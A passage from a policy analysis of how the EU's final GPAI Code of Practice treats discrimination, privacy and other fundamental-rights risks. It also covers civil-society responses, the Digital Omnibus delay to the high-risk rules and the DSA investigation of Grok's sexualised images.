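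CDT Europe overstated its case when it concluded that the drafters had removed "all incentives" to account for fundamental rights, because the conditional duty remained. But a developer judging its own model had a financial interest in keeping the list of risks short.

### International norms and companies' own frameworks

CDT Europe also argued that the third draft departed from international practice, which Article 56 of the AI Act requires the drafters to take into account. It noted that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. But the report uses "systemic" for broad effects on society, including on jobs and market concentration, rather than as the AI Act defines it. CDT Europe also wrote that the third draft omitted environmental risks altogether, but they were on the draft's optional list.

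The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary G7 document for developers of advanced AI, is a better precedent. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that the Act's legislators had taken Recital 110 almost entirely from it. The Hiroshima code asks organisations to "devote attention to" risks including bias, discrimination and privacy. This supports asking developers to consider these risks, but it doesn't settle whether every developer must carry out a full assessment. The op-ed also cited the OECD's AI principles and declarations from AI summits, which endorse human rights in more general terms.

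*Civil society's urgent warning* disputed the drafters' reliance on what companies already do. It said that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Google's and Meta's frameworks for advanced models omitted bias and discrimination. A list modelled on such frameworks would be easier to adopt but would have the same gaps. Hugging Face also renewed its objection to the choice of mandatory risks.

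The signatories cited a list of hazards for GPAI models from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, to show that developers could identify such harms in practice. They asked Virkkunen to ensure that the final Code's list of systemic risks included child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights. The negotiators went further and urged her to reject the Code if it failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy.

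## The final Code, CDT Europe's response and what followed

The drafters did not return discrimination to the mandatory list. Under the final Safety and Security chapter of 10 July 2025, every signatory with a systemic-risk model still has to assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. But the drafters replaced the optional list with a procedure in which every signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights.

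### How a provider identifies systemic risks

Samwald and colleagues call the four mandatory risks "specified systemic risks". A provider has to assess them however unlikely it thinks they are. To find any others, it goes through three steps before releasing a model:

1. It lists risks that could come from the model and be systemic, under the five types of harm named in Article 3(65), one of which is harm to fundamental rights. The provider has to draw on the chapter's examples, which include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, CSAM and NCII.
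2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

For the initial list, the provider must also consider outside information, such as published research, past incidents and anything relevant the AI Office has told it.

The developer of the model that gives lower rankings to job applicants with foreign names has to consider discrimination because the chapter names it as an example. The developer can't easily dismiss the problem because other companies build the recruitment tools, since signatories recognise that an assessment should cover the software into which others may foreseeably build the model. The chapter's list of sources of risk includes "discriminatory bias", the number of people using a model, and any capability that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

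The developer may still conclude that the risk is not systemic. The drafters turned the conditions in Article 3(65) into three essential characteristics of systemic risk, so a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to qualify. They also added six contributing characteristics, including speed, irreversibility and whether the risk increases with the model's reach. CDT Europe's argument about scale therefore has some weight under the final Code, but reach can't make a risk systemic if it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

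Another contributing characteristic is that a risk increases with a model's capabilities. This counts against the looser reading of "specific to", under which a risk qualifies if advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. If that were enough, the drafters would not have needed to list it separately as a contributing factor. But they also kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list even though weaker models can manipulate people, which supports the looser reading. Because they did not define "specific to", developers that found more hidden prejudice in their larger models, as Hofmann and colleagues did, could reasonably disagree about whether to treat discrimination as systemic.

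A provider must therefore consider a rights risk, analyse it and decide that it does not meet the definition before setting it aside. The provider must describe this process in its Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model, and keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. However, the chapter does not expressly require a separate explanation for each rejected risk, so a provider could try to dismiss discrimination, privacy and NCII in a few general sentences.

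A provider could reverse a rejection in light of new research on bias, because it has to repeat the whole procedure whenever it updates the report. For its most capable models, it normally has to do this at least every six months, though it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. It also has to update the report if, for example, a serious incident undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

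The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the final version "tries to split the difference" between the drafters and their critics. That is a fair description of the procedure, because the drafters had only asked providers in the third draft to consider rights risks "as appropriate". The drafters made no concessions, however, on the legal test.

### What a provider must do about a rights risk

The table compares a provider's duties for the four specified risks with its duties for a risk such as discrimination.

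| Duty | Specified risks | Discrimination and other rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Always | Always |
| Write scenarios, test the model, and estimate probability and severity | Always | Only if the provider identifies the risk as systemic |
| Define measurable risk tiers | Always | Only if systemic; the provider can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Bring in independent external evaluators | With two exceptions | Only if systemic, with the same exceptions |
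| Report serious incidents | Always | Always |

The third draft required providers to set risk tiers only for the four mandatory systemic risks. The final Code extends this duty to other risks that a provider identifies as systemic, which is a gain for CDT Europe. A provider that identifies discrimination as systemic must define tiers for it, including at least one that the model has not reached, or explain what other criteria it will use. It can release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. This comes close to the red lines for fundamental rights that CDT Europe asked for in March.

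The tiers fit discrimination awkwardly, though. Providers must define them by a model's capabilities and may also include its tendencies. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because the danger depends on the model's skill. Discrimination depends mostly on tendency, because a model needs no unusual skill to favour one surname over another. Many providers would therefore have a plausible argument for using other criteria, which the chapter does not require to be measurable.

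CDT Europe had also asked in 2024 for an explicit weighing of probability and severity. Providers now have to estimate both for every systemic risk they identify, although a rating in words, such as "moderate", is enough.

Incident reporting is the one strong duty that does not depend on the provider's own view of which risks are systemic. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the signatory must report it to the AI Office within 15 days of learning of the model's role. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The signatory must also investigate the causes, including the outputs that contributed to the harm. But discrimination is harder to detect than a death or a cyberattack, and a developer may never learn that an employer's tool has rejected people unlawfully.

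### CDT Europe's response

CDT Europe published its reaction on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code. ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance* lists it as *CDT Europe's Reaction to the Final Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI Draft*. According to second-hand reports, CDT Europe welcomed the inclusion of fundamental-rights risks.

The drafters did less about two other objections that CDT Europe had raised in March. One was that the third draft did not require external assessors to examine risks beyond those the provider had identified. The final Code doesn't require this either. If a provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, no outside evaluator has to test the model for bias or review that decision.

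Even when a developer identifies a risk, it can do without external evaluators if it searches for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The developer can also skip external evaluation if its model is no riskier than one that it or another company has already assessed as safe.

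The final text gives outside researchers some useful protections after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. But the access is for studying systemic risks, so a researcher who wants to test for bias has a much weaker claim to it if the developer has decided that bias is not a systemic risk.

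CDT Europe's other objection, that secrecy had become the default, applies fully to the final Code. Signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office receives the full versions.

Some of the AI Act's negotiators had similarly mixed views. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei as saying that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had won important concessions. Benifei and other members of the European Parliament, including Michael McNamara and Axel Voss, also objected to late cuts that affected public transparency.

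In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights group WITNESS, which works on video and the authenticity of online content, likewise welcomed the broader treatment of risk but regretted the weak provisions on third-party evaluation. Industry thought the Code still went too far. The technology trade association CCIA Europe called the burden on AI providers "disproportionate" in its statement *AI Act* (2025). The rights procedure probably adds little to that burden, because providers have to test for and reduce only the risks they judge to be systemic.

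### Signatories and the AI Office

Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* reports that for the first year, until 1 August 2026, the Commission said it would not treat signatories as breaking their commitments if they failed to implement all of them immediately.

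The limits on publication make it hard for outsiders to judge what signatories do about fundamental rights. Civil society groups had faulted Google's and Meta's earlier frameworks for omitting discrimination, but under the final Code such an omission could mean either that the company never considered discrimination, which would breach its commitments, or that it considered discrimination and rejected it as a systemic risk in a report only the AI Office has seen. Bias tests reported in a company's public documents don't show which is true, because developers can run such tests for commercial or ethical reasons without treating discrimination as a systemic risk under the Act.

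The AI Office, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, is much better placed to find out. It can check whether a Model Report describes how the company dealt with the chapter's examples and ask for records of the decisions behind it.

The AI Office could fault a provider that skipped the procedure relatively easily, but it would find it harder to act against one that followed every step and concluded that discrimination was not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would then have to take a position on the meaning of Article 3(65), which the Code's drafters left open, and it could read the article more broadly than they did.

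### The delay to the high-risk rules

When the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list, they relied partly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, companies including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral AI asked the Commission to suspend the Act for two years. The Commission resisted at first, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus.

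Liberties, a civil liberties network, reports that EU lawmakers agreed on the changes to the AI Act on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament adopted them in June. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) gives the new compliance dates. Many of the systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems in Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws, have until 2 August 2028.

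This widened the gap CDT Europe had described. From August 2026 to December 2027, the AI Act does not require the maker of a CV-screening tool to manage risks to fundamental rights or examine its data for bias. For those 16 months, the Act regulates the tool much as it does an ordinary chatbot. Model developers' duties were not postponed, so the developer's own assessment became the main check on bias under the Act, and the developer may decide that it doesn't need a full one. The GDPR and equality law still apply to employers, with the same limits as before.

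Some of the effects could outlast the delay. *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the European civic-freedoms non-profit ECNL, warns that companies are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the new deadline. They have an incentive to do so because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their makers change the design significantly. A biased recruitment tool released in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, also objects that lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and towards separate product rules. That change has no end date, though it matters more for physical safety than for discrimination.

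The public register of high-risk systems will also be late. Companies must enter systems used in areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers before they switch them on. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission will not set up the register until the second half of 2027. Until then, researchers and rejected applicants will find it harder to learn which systems are on the market.

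CCIA Europe (2026) called the delay "the bare minimum" because the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems were still missing. Without them, companies have to work out for themselves what the law's general requirements mean for a particular product. The missing standards are a fair reason to give companies more time, but they also weaken the argument of the drafters, who had treated those requirements as an alternative to assessing discrimination in the model.

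Industry had also hoped for changes to the model rules. Euronews (2025) reports that CCIA criticised the Commission's proposal for leaving the computing-power threshold for systemic risk unchanged. With a higher threshold, some models would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers might then have had no duty to consider fundamental rights under the Code's safety chapter. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw the proposal as deregulation that almost exclusively benefited large technology companies. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues instead that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time without fixing this.

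### Grok and sexualised images

The drafters had also named the DSA as a better way to deal with some of the risks they dropped. A case involving Grok, a chatbot available on the social network X, tested this. After users made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA in January 2026.

The case showed that existing law can apply to this kind of harm. Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess risks, including before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. But the duty applied only because Grok was part of such a platform, a limit CDT Europe had pointed out in March 2025. A small company could offer the same model in its own app without that duty.

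The final Code may not fill the gap. A developer has to consider NCII because the chapter names it as an example. But much weaker image models can make such pictures, and people used purpose-built "nudifier" apps well before Grok. A developer could therefore conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and release its model without a full assessment. CDT Europe wanted NCII on the mandatory list because the harm is well documented and easy to spread, but neither fact alone satisfies the legal test.

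During the Omnibus negotiations, EU lawmakers considered a more direct solution, a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes a dispute over when the ban should start. McNamara thought it could apply as early as July 2026, while the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a date around February 2027. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the 2025 op-ed with Lazaro Cabrera, warned that the later date would allow "almost one year of harm".

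Such a ban would cover only images made without consent, so a company would need to verify that the person shown had agreed. CDT Europe cautioned that these checks could endanger privacy, especially for vulnerable groups. An app might, for instance, ask people for identity documents and keep them alongside intimate pictures. CDT Europe also cautioned that the checks would not stop all harmful images.
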